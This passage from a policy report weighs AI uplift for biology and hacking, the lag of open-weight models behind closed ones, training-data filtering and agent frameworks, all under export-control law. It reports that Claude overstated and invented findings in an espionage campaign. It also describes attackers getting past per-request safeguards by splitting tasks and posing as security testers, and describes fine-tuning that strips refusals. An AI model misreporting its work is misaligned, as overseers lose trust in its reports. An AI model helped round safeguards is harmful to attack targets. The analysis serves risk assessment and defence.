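| Growing human cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing human cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial did not show that AI helped people finish the core tasks, but so few finished that the result is imprecise. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

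After the trial, the researchers chose a statistical model that combined the tasks. They used it to estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even some harm, but makes a very large average benefit unlikely. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The AI group also learned to grow cells about six days sooner.

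The participants' accounts fit the idea of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with AI found it less helpful by week eight than they had in week two, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

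Some of the shortfall may be due to the users. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model find a fault. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. AISI, however, reports that novices in its internal studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It gives no figures, so the published trial deserves more weight for now.

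The result surprised most specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict it. Their median guess was that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The virologists guessed 40 per cent, which suggests that experts may forget how hard their work is for beginners. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which AI raised success fivefold, from 5 to 25 per cent, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only about doubled, so they evidently expected other barriers to remain.

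### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Software requires no hands-on laboratory work, and the cost of skilled work has fallen much further there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and after 11 days the new version passed all of the existing tests.

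Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the job by hand. At 230 working days each, that is 690 days of labour, roughly 60 times as much as with AI. The saving in money was smaller because the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Assuming an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the manual version would have cost $750,000, and the total with AI was a little under a quarter of that.

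The estimate for doing the work by hand is Sumner's own, and he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The result is easier to check than the estimate. Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and found what appeared to be the new version of Bun. Sumner also lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed.

This was a favourable case for AI because the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and more than a million automatic checks showed where the new one went wrong. The agents could see a mistake and try again within minutes. A beginner growing cells may wait days to find out whether a step worked, and the result may not show what caused a failure. Writing attack software is closer to the programming case, since an automatic check can often show at once whether an exploit has run.

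Sumner says that without AI, the realistic alternative was to do nothing and keep fixing bugs. A fall in A therefore saves money on existing projects and also leads people to start projects they would never otherwise have attempted. It could likewise lead people to attempt misuse they would never otherwise have tried.

### How far A has fallen

| Kind of assembly | Measured change | Main weakness |
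|---|---|---|
| Moving a well-tested program to a new language | About 60 times less labour and 4 times less money | One project, with an estimated baseline |
| Biology problems on paper or a computer | Accuracy up from about 5 to 17 per cent | No laboratory work |
| A typical laboratory task, for a beginner | Success multiplied by about 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) | Models from mid-2025 |
| Several laboratory tasks together, for a beginner | No clear change | Very few successes |

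In the opening section's invented example, assembly (A) cost 2,000 and getting past the gate cost 500, so AI would have to cut A more than fourfold before a misuser with free components would choose assembly. The software saving would be just enough, lowering A to about 470.

Laboratory work is different because A is a sum of several costs. Suppose planning accounts for 400 of the 2,000 and bench work for 1,600. Even if AI eliminated the planning cost, A would still be 1,600. Using a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on the three core tasks together by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. At 1.32, a group that recruited beginners until one succeeded would need about 12 people instead of 15. If the cost of bench work fell in proportion, it would drop to about 1,200, or to about 680 at the top of the range. Either way, the gate would still be the cheaper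 route.

That calculation applies to beginners using the models of mid-2025. According to METR, four frontier models came out during the trial. Several generations have followed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that models as capable as Mythos Preview are advanced enough in biology that someone could misuse them to make dangerous weapons. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, but their first forecasts had been badly wrong. Reflection reported in November that its own laboratory trials were at an early stage.

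The evidence is thinnest for people who already have some laboratory skill. A trained technician may be able to carry out a procedure but not plan it, and AI has helped most with planning. The bench work already takes such a person little effort, so better plans could remove most of what remains of A. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* raises a similar concern about organised groups, which can pool their members' skills and use better information. Trials with beginners cannot measure either effect, and METR wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now.

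Staff time is a bigger obstacle than cost to running more of these studies. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one leading biology question test, but took four people more than a year. METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. If a trial found that a hosted model was giving dangerous help, its developer could tighten the safeguards. METR accepts that the plan does not work for a model whose release can't be undone.

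## Model weights: component or finished capability

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer tighten the safeguards on those copies, even if a later trial finds them inadequate. This matters more for weights than for most published components, which do nothing until a skilled person builds something with them. A user can get the same model file to translate a contract, tutor a child or look for flaws in a web server just by asking.

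Published encryption code comes close to being a finished capability. The code on Karn's disk needed only a few commands to become a working cipher, but it could then only encrypt messages, so officials at least knew what they were controlling. The method in Fouchier's flu paper also had one purpose, and using it took a laboratory, materials and years of practice. Model weights have many purposes and, for work done entirely on a computer, supply much of the skill as well as the knowledge.

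Changing a finished model is also cheap, because fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples, costs far less than training one from scratch.

Someone who has a model's weights still needs hardware to run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory, so most people would rent servers or pay a company to run the model for them. That company can refuse a customer, but the customer can go to another one. People can run smaller models without such a company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free tools that run compressed models on consumer machines, where no provider can monitor them.

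When a model can finish a task alone, the cost of assembly (A in the opening section) is little more than the price of the computing.

### What a developer gives up on release

A developer who releases a model's weights loses control over who uses it. The developer also can no longer screen every request and answer with separate programs called classifiers, or repair a safeguard that fails, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Clark argues in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes governments can intervene through a small number of companies, and that models like Kimi K3 invalidate that assumption. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, but the description of the policies seems fair.

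The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and people who hold the weights can undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently defeat existing methods for making safeguards tamper-resistant.

Gomes objects that hosted models have the same weakness, since researchers have cheaply removed an OpenAI model's safeguards through the company's own fine-tuning service. That is true, but OpenAI can inspect what customers submit, turn customers away or close the service, and nobody can do any of this for a downloaded copy.

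### A lag of four to seven months

Closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, have consistently been the best at hacking. If a comparable open model arrives some months later, defenders have those months to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without the developer's safeguards. AISI first published an estimate of this lag in July 2026.

The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need:

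- 18 tasks need a technical background but little knowledge of security.
- 25 need roughly one to three years in the field.
- 19 need three to ten years.
- 8 need more than ten years.

Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

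The second kind of test checks whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which each stage of an attack makes the next one possible. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs, each using up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

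GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was released. AISI's summary gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for both open models, but V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was evidently longer. The 4 to 7 month range describes the best open model available. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

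Open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs could differ. A full-length run with any of these models costs far less than 20 hours of an expert's time, but GLM-5.2 got only a third of the way through The Last Ones.

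AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer test networks than short tasks. The networks had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A model may stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the test can't distinguish the two. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

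### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence.

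The evaluators used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and scores how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. In the table, the American models' ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's failure to reach the top level come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

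| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself, if someone told it to and gave it initial access. With so few runs, K3's true success rate could be under 1 per cent or over 40 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, an attacker who can keep trying has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven runs, though on a real network the failures might alert someone.

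The evaluators called the results preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with the main safeguards switched off, so the table compares the models' capabilities rather than what the public could get from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. The practical gap for a malicious outsider was therefore smaller than the one in the table.

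Irregular, a security company, ran its own copy of K3 and reached similar conclusions. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. K3 solved none of the company's hardest tasks, which involve open-ended research on real targets.

The Decoder suggests a reason for K3's weak hacking scores. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on an Anthropic model's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught K3 little about exploits. If this is right, the safeguards on a hosted model can limit both what its users can do and what open models learn from its answers, though any such protection lasted only about three months.

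### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and it released the weights in November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

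Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that K3.1 Pro completed the first range in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. That range has antivirus software on every machine and a 23-step attack path. On a harder version, where the model starts outside the network with no passwords, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten runs and Mythos 5 never quite finished. Neither model broke into the third network, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need to remove any safeguards.

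Each successful run cost about $42, but an attacker would also pay for the failed runs. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on the first range and about $420 on the harder version.

As before, the ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. AISI had also planted a way in on the first two networks. With ten or twelve runs per range, the tests could miss a modest difference between the models.

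The research group Epoch AI has made its own estimates of the lag from collections of published test scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking, and Epoch AI also tracks general ability.

| Measured by | What it measured | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
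| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Barry | Hacking, combined scores | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Three newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 on average |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering how different the tests are. But the risk can change even if the lag is steady, because how much ability open models gain as they catch up depends on how fast the closed models were improving. In July the best open model matched closed models from before the large jump in hacking ability in spring 2026. By November an open model had caught up with that jump. The next jump may be larger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, although it has no planted way in.

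### Leaving the dangerous material out

If nobody can take back published weights, a developer might try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text without material related to biological threats.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". If it finds at least two, it passes the document to a small AI classifier, which checks whether the document is about the unwanted subject. Over 90 per cent of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8 per cent of those in the main phase of training.

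The researchers tested the filtered models with questions that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge. One concerns H5N1 flu spreading through the air between mammals, the subject of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers. The models did badly on these questions, but filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, which was more than ten times the resistance earlier methods had achieved. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data, so a determined group with more text and computing power might get further.

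A more serious limit is that the filtered models could still use dangerous material if a person or a search tool supplied it. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but every combination failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it documents. Filtering is therefore most useful when the missing information is hard to find elsewhere, so it would help less with the flu papers, which are not hard to find. The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might be better at inferring the missing information from related material.

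The developers of Evo 2, an open model released in 2025 that works with DNA sequences, used the same approach. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. This category is easier to define than "dangerous text", so it was easier to exclude. Excluding it also made the model less useful to virologists with good intentions. But public databases hold many of the missing genomes, and anyone with the weights can try to train the model on them.

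Moonshot tried to filter out hacking skills before it released K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in later stages of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel.

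Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 81 per cent for the released model and 33.3 per cent for the older K3. So the removal took away 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points the model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. The test is Moonshot's own, and AISI's December assessment did not cover exploit development, so there is no outside check on the size of the effect.

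Filtering seems to have worked better in biology because much of the danger there lies in particular facts, which a filter can find. Exploiting a software flaw depends heavily on understanding how programs work, and a model needs the same understanding to fix the flaw. Moonshot could remove the security exercises, but removing programming as well would have ruined the product.

### Testing the worst case

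A developer can also find out how dangerous a model could become before publishing it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the level of risk the company calls "High", and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

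In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training tools, they first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, where it could also browse the web.

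The results reassured OpenAI. In both fields the altered model did worse overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below "High". In biology it scored lower than o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and one point higher on the fourth. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that task. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

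OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the model's training datasets. The reduction made no clear difference, since the hosted model o4-mini was trained without it and performed about the same on biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter could find, which may be why they saw a large effect and OpenAI did not.

The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance, because o3 had already beaten most experts on the virology test. Scores that high can't rule out danger, so OpenAI relied largely on its own judgement in finding that gpt-oss stayed below "High".

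A test like this also reflects the training methods and budgets of its time. After Kimi K3 was finished, Moonshot trained it further and raised its score on the company's exploit test from 33 to 81 per cent within about three months. Few attackers have Moonshot's computing power or its knowledge of the model, but the gain is much larger than the "targeted improvements" that Wallace and colleagues expected from further training of gpt-oss.

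### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. As in earlier disputes over publication, the argument is that withholding a model achieves nothing if an equally capable one is already free to download. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing open models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could not intervene once it had released the weights. On most biology tests, they found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. They had not fine-tuned the rival models for biology, so if anything the comparison overstated what gpt-oss added.

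How much risk a release adds depends on which models and tests the developer chooses for the comparison. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's exploit test. K3.1 Pro scored 81, so by that test it added nothing to what open models could already do, although the version without the data removal would have set a new record. But on AISI's simulated networks, K3.1 Pro reached a level that no open model had reached before, so by that test it added a good deal of risk.

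Moonshot justified the release mainly by comparison with closed models. Maier reports that the company does not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the public uses those models through an interface with safeguards. Comparing raw ability leaves out the main difference between a hosted model and a downloaded one, which is that a hosted model's provider can refuse a request.

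Gomes argues more broadly against restriction, because capable weights are already in circulation and no single country can contain them. In Gomes's view, limits without an alternative may push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, and would hurt countries that can't train their own models. Gomes would prefer to put checks in the chips that run the models. The case against trying to suppress models people already have is strong, but it is less relevant to whether a developer should publish a more dangerous one. Checks in new chips would also miss the small models that already run on ordinary computers.

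Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help fight off an intrusion by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same systems could stop millions more attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

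Bengio and colleagues object to the marginal-risk argument because small increases add up as each release raises the baseline for the next. ExploitBench scores illustrate the problem. Kimi K3 scored about eight points more than GLM-5.2, an increase that might look acceptable on its own. Six increases of that size would take open models from 24 per cent to 72, close to the 76 per cent that the leading American models scored in July. No developer would have beaten the previous best by more than eight points, so if only the marginal test were applied, no developer would be responsible for the total increase.

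A fixed limit avoids this problem. OpenAI's first question sets one, since a model that could reach "High" would fail however many similar models were available. But a developer who respects the limit may give up the benefits of a release while a rival publishes something just as dangerous. Asking both questions, as OpenAI did, seems sensible, but a fixed limit protects the public only if most leading developers keep to it.

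A developer using the marginal test should at least count the time until someone else would have published a comparable model. If that would have happened in six months, publishing now gives attackers the model six months earlier and defenders six months less to prepare. Faisal reports that AISI expects open weights to match the best closed models of December 2026 sometime in 2027. By this measure, the first developer to publish such a model would add a great deal of risk, while one that followed a few weeks later would add almost none.

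## Agent frameworks: open tools that do the assembling

A model only produces text. To repair a program or attack a network, it needs an agent framework, also called a harness or a scaffold, to run its commands and return the results. Many frameworks, like open weights, are free to download.

### From a goal to a finished job

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why the checkout page is slow and to fix it.

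1. The framework sends this goal to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line and a web browser.
2. The model writes a plan: time the page, find the slow part, change it and time the page again.
3. The model asks to use a tool by writing a request in a set format, and the framework runs the command.
4. The framework adds the output to the conversation and sends it back to the model.
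5. The model reads the output and chooses its next step, which may mean changing the plan.
6. The loop stops when the model reports that it has finished, when it reaches a limit on time or spending, or when a person steps in.

The limits matter because models often keep running when they are failing. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of coding agents, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one.

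A framework can be very simple. Mini-swe-agent gives the model a single tool, the command line, and in that test it cut off any command after 30 seconds. Fuller frameworks add tools for reading, searching and editing files. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes frameworks that also manage the model's memory and determine when a human has to step in.

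This loop isn't specific to online shops. Frameworks for security testing run the same loop with security tools and instructions for carrying out a test. General frameworks can do security work too. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex, two general coding agents, on the same security challenges as CAI, a framework built for security work.

### Ordinary parts, one operation

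In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it links to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers.

Most of the parts were ordinary. Claude Code was a commercial product for writing software. The attackers connected it to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that many harmless products use. The tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers use every day. The attackers wrote their own framework, but Anthropic found that it mainly joined existing parts and added few new capabilities.

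The framework split each operation into small tasks, gave them to copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. A safeguard that judges one request at a time is unlikely to detect this method, because each request is a component and the application exists only in the attackers' framework. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts.

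Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At those rates, one person could oversee at least six such jobs at once.

It probably did take longer, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. People had to check everything, and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

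Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because a well-resourced group built the framework and checked the results. It more strongly suggests that AI can save experts a lot of work.

### What British officials reported in 2026

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises figures on AI attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. By early 2026 the strongest public model could get through over half the steps of a lifelike simulated attack. That was nearly six times as many as the strongest model of 18 months earlier, which had barely got started, and a full attempt cost about £65.

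Models did much worse at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. No public model finished the simulation. But in April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

Real attacks were slower to change. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

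The post blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", tools designed for red teaming (authorised mock attacks) that criminals had adopted. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials named six of them. One was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. Attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models, or with access to hosted models bought from illegal resellers.

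The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but it also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". The cost model from the opening section helps to reconcile these statements. The tools were already free, so P, the cost of obtaining the components, could hardly fall further. The frameworks reduced A, the cost of assembly, by working faster than people, searching exhaustively and learning immediately from failures.

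An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little an attacker may now have to do. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Johnson reports that the agent found and exploited a well-known type of flaw within 90 minutes. Loui said many attackers were using older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome.

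The "marked rise" is unquantified, and part of it could come from better detection. The frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so victims may recognise these attacks more easily than others. The NCSC warned that later frameworks might be less conspicuous.

The agency's next post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), was published on 1 December and was more urgent. It followed AISI's tests on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

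AISI also saw the two successful models build and repair their own tools, which no model had done on its networks before. If models can do this reliably, attackers will need fewer ready-made tools, and restricting those tools will achieve less.

The result has limits. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the network had no security team and was smaller than most companies' networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, and it expected open models to reach a similar level during 2027.

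### How much the framework adds

If frameworks supply most of an agent's ability, restricting them might be worthwhile even when the model is public. Researchers can test how much frameworks contribute by running the same model in several of them. Most such comparisons use coding tasks, which are easy to score.

Frameworks used to make a large difference in coding tests. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 23.2 per cent of the problems in one test with a framework called SWE-agent and 38.8 per cent with one called Agentless. For newer Claude and Gemini models, the survey puts the advantage of the developers' own frameworks over the best open-source ones at only 2 to 4 per cent. Changing the model mattered more. In one framework, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49 to 73.2 per cent.

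The survey collected scores that different teams had reported, so some of the differences may come from how they ran the tests. Two controlled comparisons from autumn 2026 also found small effects:

- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open models on 642 tasks in three frameworks. The choice of task explained 32 per cent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 per cent and the framework 0.3 per cent.
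- *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of coding requests. It compared mini-swe-agent with three fuller frameworks, and none of them raised any model's success rate.

If the models solve about half the tasks, the 0.3 per cent of variation attributed to frameworks corresponds to a typical spread of just under 3 percentage points between them, and the 2.7 per cent attributed to models corresponds to about 8 points. The model's share would probably have been larger if the test had included a weak model.

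The framework had more effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one framework and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three. A twofold saving would matter to an attacker who pays for computing, but it is small compared with the fall in price between model generations.

Outside coding, the evidence is more mixed. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on frameworks for small models, cites a study by Starace that compared five models in three frameworks on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Changing the framework moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. *Mingbird* also cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of leading models changed with the framework. Coding probably differs because developers have trained their models heavily on coding with a command line, so a plain framework is enough.

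Some features do seem to help. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, describes an experiment in which software automatically improved a very simple framework. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points and better tools raised it by 3.3, while the new written instructions alone lowered it by 2.3. The improved framework worked with other families of models, so one person could develop it for everyone else to use.

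In security work, the framework appears to matter most for weaker models. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a framework for research on automated security testing, says that leading models do well with very simple frameworks. It cites earlier work in which more structure helped smaller models with tasks involving several machines. Johnson likewise reports that elaborate frameworks can turn older open models into powerful attack tools. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence* found that a combination of frameworks worked best, so comparing them one at a time may understate what an attacker can gain.

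Frameworks therefore account for a shrinking share of an agent's performance in coding, and probably in hacking with the strongest models. Attackers with cheap models still depend on them. But a control on frameworks would be hard to sustain even against these attackers, because a basic framework is a short program that a competent programmer or a coding model could write.

### Applying the Wassenaar wording

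The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software look like the obvious existing law for these tools. The analysis below is based on their wording, not on a ruling by any licensing authority.

Since 2017, entry 4.D.4 has covered software specially designed or modified to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software, but not software that is merely useful in an attack.

| Item | Specially designed for intrusion? | Likely treatment |
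|---|---|---|
| General agent framework | No | Outside the entry |
| Security framework, free to download | Often yes | Exempt because it is public |
| Security framework, sold commercially | Often yes | Controlled, with broad exceptions in the United States |
| Framework that attackers build for themselves | Yes | Covered on paper, but nobody applies for a licence |

Like Microsoft's Detours library, a general agent framework has an ordinary purpose but can also help an attacker. Adding security tools and instructions to the framework might count as modifying it for intrusion. But a user can often connect the tools through a standard interface and type the instructions as a request, without changing the framework. The finished application then exists only while the agent is running, so officials have no separate product to classify.

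In the 1990s, American officials controlled program slots designed for cryptography but apparently not general-purpose plug-in systems. An agent framework's connection to its tools is about as general as a plug-in system can be, so a rule covering every framework that can run a hacking tool would cover nearly all frameworks, including the one that fixed the checkout page.

Security frameworks fit the definition much better. The entry covers a red-teaming product even when its developers have good intentions, because it is still made to deliver and direct intrusion software. But when the developers publish it for anyone to download, the exemption for public software applies, as it does to the free version of Metasploit.

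The 2025 espionage campaign would have escaped the controls for another reason. The attackers built their framework for their own use, so no vendor had to export it to them, and China does not belong to Wassenaar. A licence also would not have covered tools that a model wrote during an attack.

Governments could remove the exemption for published security frameworks, though even the strict American proposal of 2015 kept it. Removing it might stop some developers from publishing new frameworks, but existing copies would remain, and it would bring back the objections that security researchers raised in response to that proposal.

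### What open frameworks do for defenders

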